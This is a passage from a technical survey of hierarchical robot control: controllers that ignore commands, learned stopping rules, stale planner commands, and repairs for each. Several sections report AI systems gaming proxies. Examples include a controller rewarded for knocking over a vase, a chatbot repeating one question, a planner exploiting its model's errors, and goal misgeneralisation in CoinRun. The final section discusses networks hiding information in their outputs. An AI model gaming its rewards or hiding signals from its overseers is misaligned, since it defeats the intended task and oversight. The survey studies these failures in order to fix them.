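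Neither sensitivity nor utility identifies a good controller, because the naive version beats the repaired one on both yet fails 85% of its tasks. Success rate alone is also insufficient, since the first version succeeds 91% of the time while ignoring its endpoints. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether written reasoning improves performance from whether it reflects the process that produces the action.

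The definitions also have gaps. Sensitivity measures how much the actions change, not whether the arm heads for the new endpoint. It also depends on how noisy the controller is. The naive version's actions varied less with the noise than the first version's did, which raises its ratio. Utility is affected because an erased endpoint still tells the arm to stay where it is. A controller that obeyed literally would fail nearly every task, and its utility would be close to its full success rate. The repaired controller still succeeded 88.8% of the time, so it mostly overrode these useless commands and seems to use an endpoint as a hint. That helps when the planner is wrong, but it also limits how firmly the planner can steer. Measuring obedience would require commanding a different reachable endpoint and recording where the arm went, as LIBERO-CF does with objects.

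Xie and colleagues studied one architecture and trained each version once, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gain. The naive version also used a slower planner than the other two, for reasons related to planning delay and not to endpoints. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 46 to 51 out of 60 trials with the repair, but this difference is too small to be conclusive.

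### Adding the missing episodes

The direct remedy is to record more than one task in each scene, and a few extra recordings can help a lot. In real-robot tests, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and a few of the alternatives. On four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one demonstration of each task and 22 with two.

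*CAST* (Glossop, Chen et al., 2025) generates the missing episodes from existing recordings. At points where a robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposes another instruction, such as going towards a door on the left, along with a simple command such as "turn left". A small policy trained only on these simple commands produces the matching motion, which *CAST* attaches to the recording as an alternative ending. The small policy is less prone to the image shortcut because its training labels come from the movements themselves, so "turn left" always goes with a left turn. The same images now appear with several commands and actions, which raises $I(a;\ell\mid v)$.

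On 27 navigation instructions in a building and a park, this training raised the success rate by 27 percentage points compared with the same model trained without the alternative endings. In tests with a robot arm, it roughly doubled the success rate when other objects were present and made little difference when there was only one plausible task, as the statistical explanation predicts. The method worked even though human judges rated only about 70% of the generated labels correct. A vision-language planner that sent the simple commands straight to the small policy did poorly, partly because it could not predict where each command would lead.

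Training on more varied tasks in each scene makes a policy depend on its commands, but it may still use them as labels for memorised movements. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models on 75 tasks in only six scenes, so knowing the scene left 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO. On the spatial-relations set, π0.5 chose the right target 99.1% of the time with the command and 16.0% with an empty one, so it was clearly using the words. Swapping the objects' positions reduced its score to 45.5%, and π0's from 98.2% to zero.

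### Rewarding and amplifying the command's effect

Lian and colleagues leave the data alone and change the training objective. Their method trains an image-only branch and a full branch together, and adds a term that approximates

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)}$$

This ratio is high for actions that are much more likely with the command than without it. The success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on four simulated tasks in unfamiliar-looking scenes, and the number of successful trials in picking up real vegetables rose from 71 to 97 out of 120.

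Pushing a controller to follow its commands can make it neglect the image. Xu and colleagues compared LangForce with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which either changes the requested object or moves the objects around. Averaged over four task sets, LangForce scored 21% and π0.5 scored 1% when the request changed, but LangForce scored only 7% to π0.5's 21% when the objects moved. Their own method, APT, first trains the controller on images and actions without commands, so that it learns to move sensibly in any layout, and then adds the commands. APT scored about 28% when the request changed and 27% when the objects moved. However, when Zhang and colleagues tested both on moved objects, APT scored 18.8% and π0.5 scored 31.7%, so APT's advantage there is uncertain.

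Counterfactual action guidance, Fang and colleagues' method, works on a finished policy. At each decision, it computes one action with the command and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the policy would move 10 cm left without a command, towards the familiar object, and 2 cm left when told to move the plate. The command shifts the action 8 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 12 cm, so the arm moves 2 cm right, towards the plate.

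On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. With a separately trained image-only model supplying $a_{\text{without}}$, the share reached 46.3%, and task success rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. Guidance also helped on top of extra demonstrations, raising successes from 22 to 30 out of 40 trials. It increased the time per decision from about 80 to 130 milliseconds. Guidance amplifies the command's effect on the action, so it cannot help when the command has no effect, and too large an ω makes the movements inaccurate.

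Guidance can also amplify the wrong effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with moved objects, it reduced π0.5's first grasps of the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes, because it strengthened the link between the word and the soup's old location. Their alternative switches off the direct route from command to action and amplifies only the route through the image. With this change, the share of moved objects that π0.5 reached in LIBERO-PRO's Object set rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%, compared with 87.7% under Fang and colleagues' method.

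### Noise and dropout on the command

Xie and colleagues' repair relied partly on dropout, which here means hiding the command in some training cases. But when Fang and colleagues applied dropout to the words of π0.5's commands, the gripper touched the requested object in only 9.5% of trials in LIBERO-CF's spatial tasks, down from 39.3%.

This is probably because the two controllers had opposite faults. Naive injection made the endpoint so informative that the controller neglected the image, and hiding or blurring the endpoint forced it to use the image again. π0.5 already relied too much on the image, and dropout further trained it to work without commands.

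## When a command ends and when it is out of date

A controller also has to stop following a command at the right moment. "Move the glass to the sink" should end when the glass is in the sink, or earlier if a guest picks it up. HIRO's planner sends a new goal every *c* steps, regardless of what has happened in between, so it doesn't have to judge when a goal is finished. An option ends according to its stopping rule β(s). A designer can write β by hand for a skill such as opening a door, but a system that learns its own skills has to learn β too.

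### Learning when to stop

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, trained the inner policies and stopping rules of a fixed number of options on the task's reward alone, with no subgoals. When the system arrives in state *s* with option *o* running, its expected future reward is

$$U(o,s)=(1-\beta_o(s))\,Q(s,o)+\beta_o(s)\,V(s)$$

Here *Q* is the value of carrying on with *o*, and *V* is the value of letting the planner choose again. A small increase in β changes *U* in proportion to *V* − *Q*. Training therefore raises β where a new choice is worth more than carrying on, and lowers it where it is worth less. If the arm is halfway to the sink, finishing might be worth 8 and a new choice 6, so β falls. If a guest has just taken the glass, finishing might be worth 1, less than a new choice, so β rises.

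In a simulated grid of four rooms, the options learned to stop mostly near the doorways, although nothing in the setup marked doorways as useful. When the goal moved, the system recovered faster than learners without options.

### Commands that end at once and commands that never end

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) describes two ways in which this training can collapse the system to a single level. Options may shrink to a single action each, so that the planner makes every decision. Alternatively, one option may never end and so cover the whole task, which leaves the planner nothing to decide.

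The first collapse follows from the rule above. If the planner always picks the option with the highest value, *V* equals that highest value. Continuing an option can then never be worth more than choosing the best one available, so training only raises β. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a more general reason: well-chosen single actions can solve any task of this kind, so training on reward alone does nothing to make options last.

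*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) introduced the usual remedy for options that end after a single step, which is to penalize switching so that a new option has to beat the current one by some margin. Options still end after one step if the penalty is too small, and the planner stays with an option that no longer works if it is too large.

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, set the charge equal to the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative. The margin is then wide when the current option is clearly best and disappears once another is equally good. Training the charge to maximise reward would drive it to zero, because a charge only ever reduces the total, so they fit it to the gap directly. In a simulated pinball task where the goal moved after 250 episodes, the new method succeeded 52% of the time over the next ten episodes,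 compared with 18% for a fixed charge.

### Whether the learned stopping rule helps

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, questioned whether a stopping rule trained on reward contributes anything. Such training pushes the rule towards continuing an option only if *Q*(s, o) is greater than *V*(s). If the planner picks the highest-valued option and the stopping rule uses the same values, *Q*(s, o) never exceeds *V*(s), so every option ends after one step, as if β were fixed at 1.

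The rule can do harm when the planner sometimes tries an option to learn about it but the stopping test ignores this. An option that looks good on current estimates then keeps running, and the planner never gets to try the alternative. Liu and Jing constructed a case with two options in which the rule loses at least (T − 2)/64 in reward over *T* steps, compared with perfect choices, while always stopping loses at most about 64 ln *T* + 2. After a million steps, the rule has lost at least 15,600 and always stopping has lost at most about 886. In other cases the rule does better, because it keeps the planner from trying an option that really is worse.

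They tested this in the four-room grid, which has 104 open cells and a goal in one doorway. In some versions the robot slipped to a neighbouring cell or jumped to a random one. They trained each system for 1,000 episodes with 350 different random seeds, then froze it and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, capped at 1,000. The grid is small enough to work out the correct moves in every cell.

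With a penalty of one point per step, going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps from 962.5 to 117.4 with learned stopping rules, and from 963.2 to 122.5 with β fixed at 1. The benefit of having more options therefore didn't depend on options lasting longer than a single step. In another set of results, which Liu and Jing measured during training with a reward only at the goal, learned stopping reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. The claim that learned stopping "contributes nothing" is a little too strong for these results.

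### More skills can hide a broken controller

The benefit came from a fault in the options' inner policies. With the original settings, one lucky result can permanently lock in an option's behaviour in a cell. If the first move it tries seems better than average by 0.032, the probability of that move jumps from 25% to over 99.9%. The option then almost never tries the other moves, so it can't discover that it chose wrongly. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis.

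They counted the stuck cells in a version of the grid with frequent random jumps:

| Options | Average option stuck on a wrong move | All options stuck | Planner picks a stuck option when another would work | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% of cells | 59% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 59% | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 59% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 59% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

Adding options cut the share of cells where every option failed from 59% to 4%, because the options got stuck in different cells. No individual option improved. If their failures had been fully independent, the share would have fallen to 1.5%. With eight options, most of the remaining errors came from the planner, which often picked a stuck option when a working one was available.

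Liu and Jing then repaired the fault. They trained systems for 500 episodes, copied them, and made one copy of each take a random action 10% of the time for the remaining 500. They tested both copies without random actions. These are the average steps to the goal over five versions of the grid, with a reward only at the goal:

| Options | Without added exploration | With added exploration |
|---|---|---|
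| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

The repair improved the single option with all 350 seeds, making it about as good as eight unrepaired options. With eight options, the repair made performance slightly worse. A neural-network version in continuous space showed the same pattern, with one option alone taking nearly the full 1,000 steps and random exploration reducing this to between 250 and 300.

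A table-clearing robot could have the same problem. Suppose it has eight grasping skills. Each fails on most glasses, but for nearly every glass, at least one works. The robot's success rate would rise with each skill added, and an engineer might conclude that the planner was making good use of a rich set of skills. Testing each skill alone would show that it fails on most glasses. It would also show which glasses it works on, which the planner needs to know to choose the right skill.

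Counting stuck states requires knowing the correct action in every state, which is possible in a small grid but not in a kitchen. These experiments also kept the goal in one place. Knowing when to abandon an option may matter more after the goal moves, as in the pinball task.

### Rewarding predictable endings

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, separate the stopping rule from the task's reward. The inner policy still learns from reward, but β learns to minimise

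$$H(X_f\mid o)$$

which is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the state $X_f$ in which option *o* ends. An option that always ends just inside the doorway has an entropy of zero. One that ends equally often in four different places has an entropy of two bits.

The measure pools all the states from which the option starts, which discourages options from collapsing to single steps. If an option always stops immediately, its end state is perfectly predictable from any one starting state, but across many starting states it ends in as many places as it began. To train β, the system learns a model of where each option tends to end, then raises β in the most common end states and lowers it in states on the way to them.

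In the four-room grid, options with more predictable endings were also more useful for planning. But the measure doesn't depend on where an option ends, so an option that always finishes in a useless corner scores as well as one that always finishes at the door. S3's preference for predictable subgoals had the same weakness with locked doors. An option that never ends is also a problem because it has no end state to score. Harutyunyan and colleagues didn't see this in their experiments, but they have no general way to rule it out. Liu and Jing's proof covers only stopping rules trained on reward, and they leave open whether a rule trained for predictable endings does better.

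### Commands with an arrival time

Levy and colleagues' controllers learn to reach each subgoal as quickly as possible, so commands take less time as training goes on. This causes trouble when something else in the scene is moving. Suppose a platform reaches the edge of a gap 30 steps after the robot sets off. The planner has learned to send "go to the edge" and then "step forward", which works because the controller takes 30 steps to get there. After more training, the controller takes only 12, so the robot steps into the gap before the platform arrives.

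Hindsight relabelling can't fix this. The slow and the fast controller would both be correctly recorded as having been asked to reach the edge and having reached it, but the platform is in a different place when each one arrives.

Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, add a time Δt to the subgoal *g* in each command. The controller receives the time remaining and earns a reward only if the robot is at *g* when the time runs out. Control then returns to the planner, whether or not the robot has arrived. They prove that, with hindsight relabelling, the planner's records stay valid as the controller improves, provided the rest of the scene moves independently of the robot. A racket hitting a ball breaks this condition, but only for an instant, and the planner can learn to schedule a subgoal for the moment of contact.

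In a simulated game with a moving platform, the method reached a success rate of about 86%, compared with about 40% for Levy and colleagues' older method. In a simulated tennis task, it returned about 40% of balls to the target area. The older method got worse at this task after 1.5 million steps because its controller had become too fast. Results on both tasks varied a lot between training runs.

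Gürtler and colleagues also added arrival times to the older method's subgoals without changing anything else, and the method did worse in the platform game. Arrival times helped only when they also ended the command. Otherwise, if the robot missed its time, the controller kept pursuing the expired subgoal until it had used up its allowance of actions.

### Planners slower than the scene

On a real robot, a command can be out of date before the controller receives it, because the planner takes time to compute and the scene keeps changing. Many navigation tests don't measure this effect because they pause the simulator while the model runs. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners*, tested seven systems among simulated pedestrians, with and without the pause. All seven did worse when the simulator kept running. NaVid's success rate,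 for example, fell from 36.4% to 25.4%.

One response is to speed up the planner, as Xie and colleagues did for their two-armed robot. Another is to let the controller act without waiting for the planner. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, distinguish two delays. Execution staleness is the time between a camera image and the action based on it, and context staleness is the age of the command that the controller is using. If the planner and controller take turns, every action waits for both, so a larger planner makes the robot react more slowly.

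DASH runs the planner and the controller as separate processes. The planner is a vision-language model whose internal vectors serve as the command. At each update, the controller combines the latest vectors with a new camera image, which it processes through its own vision network. A controller update then takes 50 milliseconds, regardless of the planner's size.

A controller trained in the usual way has only seen commands and images from the same moment. During DASH's training, the planner therefore receives an image from slightly earlier, with a random delay up to the longest one measured on the running system. The controller receives the current image and learns the action that suits it. The results on 50 simulated tasks were:

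| Planner size (parameters) | Updates per second, taking turns | Updates per second, DASH | Success, taking turns | Success, separate processes only | Success, DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 9.7 | 20 | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 7.6 | 20 | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 5.5 | 20 | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.1 | 20 | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

Running the processes separately did not help until the controller had also trained on old commands, and even then the gains over taking turns were small. Each figure comes from 250 trials and has a standard error of about three points, so no single row is conclusive, though the differences in all four are in the same direction. The new camera image had a clearer effect. Without the controller's own vision network, success with the 4-billion-parameter planner was only 55.0%.

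On a real humanoid, DASH succeeded in 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, compared with 16 of 24 for the version that took turns. That version also joined one stretch of motion to the next more crudely, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to this. Almost nothing except the robot moved in these tasks, so a command that was a fifth of a second old was nearly always still correct. Training on old commands might also teach a controller to rely on them less, as dropout did with π0.5, and these success rates can't rule that out.

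### Holding, matching and blending old commands

*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) deals with delays of 1.5 to 3 seconds in a delivery robot that drives along campus pavements and consults a vision-language model over a mobile connection. The paper calls the robot's fast component a planner, but this report calls that component the controller and the vision-language model the planner. Five times a second, the controller proposes 64 paths for the next four seconds and scores them. The planner receives the camera image with the highest-scoring paths drawn on it and replies with the number of one path.

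On about 2,000 recordings of difficult scenes, the planner's choice was on average 1.16 metres from the path a human operator had taken, compared with 1.64 metres for the controller's own first choice. The controller chose better on routine scenes. The planner's advice is therefore useful in difficult scenes, but it always refers to a path that starts from the robot's earlier position.

The simplest policy is to hold the old path, driving along it until the next answer arrives. Streaming sends a new query every second without waiting for replies and drives along the path in the newest one. Matching instead looks among the controller's current proposals for the one closest to what remains of the old path. Blending adds that closeness to the controller's own score for each current path *p*:

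$$S_{\text{new}}(p)=S(p)+\lambda\,e^{-\Delta t/T}\,\mathrm{Sim}(p,p_{\text{old}})$$

where Δt is the age of the advice, λ sets its weight and *T* sets how fast it fades. A second version mixes probabilities instead of scores, which limits the planner's influence. With the settings on the real robot, advice that is 2.7 seconds old makes up about 44% of the mixture.

A human supervisor took over whenever the robot was about to do something unsafe. Deviation is how far the robot's path departed from the controller's own first choice, given as the 90th percentile:

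| Use of the planner's answer | Takeovers per 100 m | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (controller alone) | 3.49 | 0 m |
| Hold | 8.15 | 3.99 m |
| Stream | 4.40 | 3.36 m |
| Match, one query at a time | 1.74 | 3.42 m |
| Blend scores | 1.31 | 1.77 m |
| Blend probabilities | 0.87 | 1.56 m |

Holding the old path was worse than having no planner. Matching it to a current path departed from the controller's first choice nearly as far as holding did, but needed less than a quarter as many takeovers. So the planner's judgement was still useful after two or three seconds, when its coordinates no longer were. A robot followed the planner's intention more faithfully by finding a current path with the same purpose than by driving the commanded path exactly.

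The ranking of matching and the two kinds of blending is less certain. Most of the published rates are close to multiples of 0.44, so the best method may have had as few as two takeovers and the controller alone as few as eight.

There is also no direct evidence that fading old advice helps. In simulation, blending scores kept success above 80% with a five-second delay, while success with holding fell almost to zero by four seconds. But switching off the fading slightly improved the results, because the simulated planner always chose correctly for the moment of the query and nothing else in the scene moved. Peng and colleagues keep the fading in case the scene changes, but their real-robot trials did not include a version without it.

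Sending guidance before the planner has finished is another way to reduce the delay. In their tests with pedestrians, Hu and colleagues passed the planner's internal vectors to the controller while the planner was still writing its answer. Compared with waiting for the full answer, this cut the update time from 0.788 to 0.185 seconds and raised the success rate from 24.8% to 34.8%. The rate of collisions with people hardly changed, at 29.3% against 29.7%.

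### Commitment and constant replanning

Frequent replanning reduces the risk of following an out-of-date command, but replanning too often can stall the robot. *Critic in the Loop* (Yi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot whose planner wrote a new subtask for every short stretch of motion, and the planner kept switching between subtasks. The problem was worst when the robot had to put rubbish in a thin plastic bag, because the bag changed shape with every touch and the planner kept changing the subtask until the robot stalled.

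One alternative keeps each subtask until there is a reason to drop it. A small third model uses camera images to estimate progress on the current subtask about 20 times a second. The system calls the planner only if this model detects that the subtask is complete, that an accident has happened, or that there has been no progress for 180 frames. If there has been no progress, the arms return to a neutral position before the call. The planner also receives a note of what has just happened.

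With this arrangement, successes rose from 19 to 33 out of 40 trials in arranging tableware and from 0 to 4 out of 10 in tidying the desk. The improvement can't all be attributed to commitment, because the two-level version also lacked the note and the reset. The largest gain, from 1 to 7 out of 10, came when a cup was on the side where cups had never stood in training, and Yi and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reset.

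Frequent updates seem to have helped in the pedestrian tests and hurt in the plastic bag case. The reason may be what changes between updates. Hu and colleagues' partial guidance came from a single answer still in progress, so successive updates probably mostly agreed. Yi and colleagues' two-level planner started again each time, with no record of its last decision. DASH and the delivery robot also revise the motion many times for each command from the planner.

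Committing to a subtask makes the robot depend on its monitor. If a guest takes the glass and the monitor doesn't detect this as an accident, the arm may keep reaching for the empty spot for 180 frames, or nine seconds at 20 frames a second, before the planner checks the scene again.

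## Commands met to the letter and commands exploited

A controller can follow an up-to-date command exactly and on time, putting the glass in the sink but breaking a vase on the way. The usual cause is a proxy, a number that stands in for what someone wants but can rise while the outcome gets worse. The controller's subgoal reward is a proxy for the planner's intention. The planner also uses proxies, such as a learned model's prediction of where a command will lead, and its search can find commands that score well only because the model is wrong. Researchers describe both problems as gaming or exploitation, but neither requires intent to deceive. Training and search keep whatever scores highest, and sometimes it scores high because the proxy differs from the aim.

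### Rewards for obedience

Dayan and Hinton deliberately based a sub-manager's reward on whether it carries out its manager's order, a rule they called reward hiding. The manager rewards the sub-manager for carrying out the order even if this does nothing for the manager's own task, and gives no reward if the sub-manager fails to carry out the order but happens to complete that task.

The rule lets the lower levels learn while the higher levels are still making mistakes. A sub-manager in the maze can become good at going east long before the system has found the goal. The higher levels learn only from moves in which every level below did as ordered, so they don't credit an order for a success that happened by accident. Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that a sub-manager that knew more about the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every sub-manager had to consider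 the larger task, each would face a problem as big as the whole maze.

The cost shows up when a shortcut does damage. Suppose an arm has to carry a glass 40 cm across a table in steps of 10 cm, and a vase stands halfway along the straight line. The controller's reward after each step is HIRO's $-\lVert s+g-s'\rVert$, the distance still to go with a minus sign. A detour that swings 15 cm to the side is 50 cm long:

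| Step | Reward, straight through the vase | Reward, around the vase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | −32.6 |
| 2 | −20 | −26.8 |
| 3 | −10 | −20 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −60 | −89.4 |

Both routes end at the commanded point, but the controller receives 29.4 more reward by knocking over the vase. Rewarding only arrival would have the same fault, because discounting favours the faster route.

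The planner can sometimes prevent this. If its own reward falls when the vase breaks, it can learn to send a point beside the vase and then the final point. That works only if vases broke during its training and it sends commands often enough to steer around them.

### Sharing the task reward with the controller

Vezhnevets and colleagues chose a softer version of reward hiding. Their controller maximises $R+\alpha R^{I}$, where $R$ is the task's reward, $R^{I}$ is the reward for following goals and α is the weight on $R^{I}$. If the task subtracts *P* from $R$ for a broken vase, the controller takes the detour when *P* is greater than 29.4α. A penalty of 20 is too small when α is 1 and large enough when α is 0.5. Lowering α also weakens the planner's control, and when α is zero the controller has no reward for following commands.

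In the Atari experiments, a controller trained only to follow goals did worse than one that also received the game's reward. Higher values of α went with higher scores in Gravitar and Amidar, while lower values worked better in some other games. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the idea to deeper hierarchies by adding the environment's reward to the goal-following reward at every level. These experiments measured task scores, so they don't show how much incidental damage the shared reward prevents.

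In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) gave both levels of a chatbot the same reward. The planner chose a vector for each reply, and the controller chose the words. They argue that this corrects controllers' tendency to pursue their subgoals and disregard the task. People's ratings on four scales totaled 14.49 out of 28 for this chatbot, compared with 12.24 for a version that trained the two levels separately. But the separate version differed in whether the controller's errors could adjust the planner, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of sharing the reward. The original model scored 14.27 before any reinforcement learning.

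A shared reward can also be a poor proxy itself. One of the chatbot's rewards was given for any reply that contained a question word and a question mark. When Saleh and colleagues applied this reward only to the choice of words, the model soon learned to ask one question over and over, and people rated it 9.80. They rated the two-level version 14.14 with the same reward.

### Making the planner answer for the controller

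Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, changed the planner's objective to

$$J_{\text{planner}}=J_{\text{task}}+\lambda J_{\text{controller}}$$

where $J_{\text{controller}}$ is the reward the controller collects for following commands. When a command leads to a poor result, the task reward alone doesn't reveal whether the command was a bad idea or the controller failed to carry it out. The second term helps to separate the two. During training, the method calculates how a small change in the goal would change the controller's reward, and adjusts the planner accordingly.

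In a task where a simulated ant collects apples and avoids bombs, adding the extra term to the hierarchy raised the average best score over ten runs from 3.04 to 4.10. In a simulation of a congested motorway where the system controls some of the cars, the score rose from 3,852 to 4,546. The weight λ was between 0.005 and 0.02. In the apple task, smaller weights made the controller better at reaching its goals but did not noticeably improve the task score, and larger weights slowed or stopped training.

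This method helps with commands the controller cannot carry out, but it leaves the controller's reward unchanged and so gives it no incentive to avoid breaking the vase. It can even lead the planner to pursue the controller's proxy. A command to stay put earns the controller a perfect score, so with a large enough λ the planner gains by sending it. This may be why large values of λ stopped training, though Kreidieh and colleagues say only that the controller's signal became too strong.

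### The right reward and the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy that earned high rewards in training acts competently in a new setting but seems to pursue a goal other than the intended one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this requires either too little variety in training or a proxy that is correlated with the intended goal during training but not afterwards.

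The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It did this less often as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels.

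Later work found that the fault can be easy to fix in this game. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the last 20% of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) kept the coin at the end during training, and its agent also went for the coin in new levels, but it had the advantage of continuing to learn in those levels, though without any reward.

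CoinRun has no planner, but the VLAs that reached for the place where an object had stood in training had a similar fault. More varied training data can help with that fault, but it wouldn't protect the vase, because the harmful route earns a higher reward in every kitchen. Fixing that problem takes a better reward or a more careful command. An engineer therefore needs to check which behaviour the controller's reward favoured before deciding whether to collect more data.

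### A planner that exploits its own model

Planners can exploit proxies just by searching, without further training. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in detail. It starts with LeWorldModel, a system that controls a simulated robot by predicting the results of its actions. An encoder turns each camera image into 192 numbers. A predictor estimates how a series of actions would change those numbers, and a search looks for the series whose predicted result is closest to the numbers for a goal image. The search draws many series of actions at random, keeps the best, draws new ones around them, and repeats.

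Their hierarchical version, Hi-LeWM, freezes this system and uses it as the controller. For the planner, a second encoder learns to compress a stretch of recorded actions into 32 numbers, called a macro-action, and a second predictor learns where each macro-action leads. The planner then searches for the sequence of *h* macro-actions

$$\ell^{*}_{1:h}=\arg\min_{\ell_{1:h}}\lVert \hat z_h-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2$$

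where $\hat z_h$ is the predicted state after the last one. The first predicted state in the best sequence becomes the controller's command. If there are two or more macro-actions, the formula doesn't score that first state at all. The search can also try any 32 numbers, whereas in training every macro-action came from real movements.

The main test was PushT, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The columns show how many steps separated the start from the goal in the original recording:

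| System | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Planner with free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Planner with search near the training data | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, with staged execution | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

With free search, adding a planner made the system worse at every distance. To find out why, Caselli and colleagues replaced the planner's commands with true future states from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, so the frozen controller could carry out good commands. But these states came from a path already known to reach the goal, an advantage a real planner would not normally have.

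They then examined plans of two macro-actions and measured how far each predicted state was from the corresponding state in the recording:

| Macro-actions | Error at first subgoal | Error at second subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| From the recorded actions | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by free search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search found plans that seemed to end almost exactly in the right place but had poor first subgoals. The error at the end is almost bound to be small, because the search minimises nearly the same quantity. It is also much smaller than the model's own prediction error. Even when the model received the true first state and the recorded actions, its second prediction was off by 0.104.

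When Caselli and colleagues turned first subgoals far from the recorded path back into images, the images were blurred and didn't match positions that the robot and block could easily reach, so the controller was aiming at states that may not exist. Distance from the recorded path alone wouldn't show this, because a distant subgoal could belong to another good route.

Sacrificing the first subgoal can't fully explain the 38.7%, though, because the best setting at that distance planned only one macro-action ahead, so the first predicted state was also the last. Even in a one-step plan, the search can exploit the model by choosing numbers unlike those of any real movement, for which the prediction may be badly wrong.

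### Keeping the search near real movements

The repair keeps the search close to the training data. Caselli and colleagues encoded many stretches of recorded actions to build a bank of macro-action sequences, and each candidate in the search is a sequence from the bank plus a small random change. This raised success from 38.7% to 48.7% at 50 steps, still slightly below the controller alone, and from 15.3% to 32.7% at 75 steps. Levy and colleagues' subgoal tests penalise similarly overrated commands, but they require the controller to try them, whereas this repair needs only recordings.

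In staged execution, the planner searches once at the start, stores its list of subgoals, and gives the controller a fixed time for each. Caselli and colleagues suggest that constant replanning can break up a good sequence. At a distance of 50 steps, staging raised success to 64.0% with the restricted search but only to 42.0% with the free search, so sticking to the plan helped most when the subgoals were sound. Without staging, restricting the search made almost no difference to a comparable two-step plan at that distance (34.7% against 35.3%). At 75 steps, staging did worse than replanning, probably because the stored plan was no longer reliable by the end.

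Another way to restrict the planner is to give it a fixed vocabulary. In a smaller comparison, a version with 128 learned macro-actions reached 34% at 75 steps, while the version with unrestricted numbers reached 20%. At 50 steps, the macro-action version did slightly worse, 44% against 46%. A vocabulary of 16 macro-actions didn't help at either distance, presumably because it left out movements the task needed.

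Free search worked better in a second task, moving a cube, where it reached 66.7% at the longest distance. This was close to the restricted search's 69.3% and well above the 53.3% of the controller alone. Caselli and colleagues point out that other researchers got much better PushT results from a similar planner with a larger model. For each main result, Caselli and colleagues report the best of several settings, averaged over three runs of 50 trials, and they tried more settings for the hierarchy than for the controller alone. The gain from 52.7% to 64.0% may therefore be somewhat inflated.

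### Information hidden in a command

A command can also carry information that its readers don't notice. In the best-known example, from image translation, *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) examined two networks trained together to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The rebuilt photographs contained details that weren't visible in the maps. The first network had stored these details in the maps as a faint pattern, which the second had learned to read. Training rewarded maps that looked real and rebuilt photographs that matched the originals. The pattern satisfied both requirements, so it could arise without any aim of secrecy.

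A planner and controller could do the same if training adjusts the command to suit the controller and also makes it resemble something legible. Latent Codes as Bridges does both, because its training combines the action loss with a loss that keeps the command vector close to the embedding of a written description. Small departures from that embedding could carry information missing from the description, though they could also be harmless or even useful.

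None of the experiments on hierarchical policies described so far demonstrates a hidden signal of this kind. A simple test would be to replace the planner's vector with the exact embedding of its description and check whether the robot's behaviour changes consistently. A fall in success alone would not show a hidden signal, because a controller might also do worse with any vector slightly different from those in its training. Systems that block the controller's errors from adjusting the planner, such as Vezhnevets and colleagues', remove the most direct way for such a signal to develop.

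### Whether more layers make it worse

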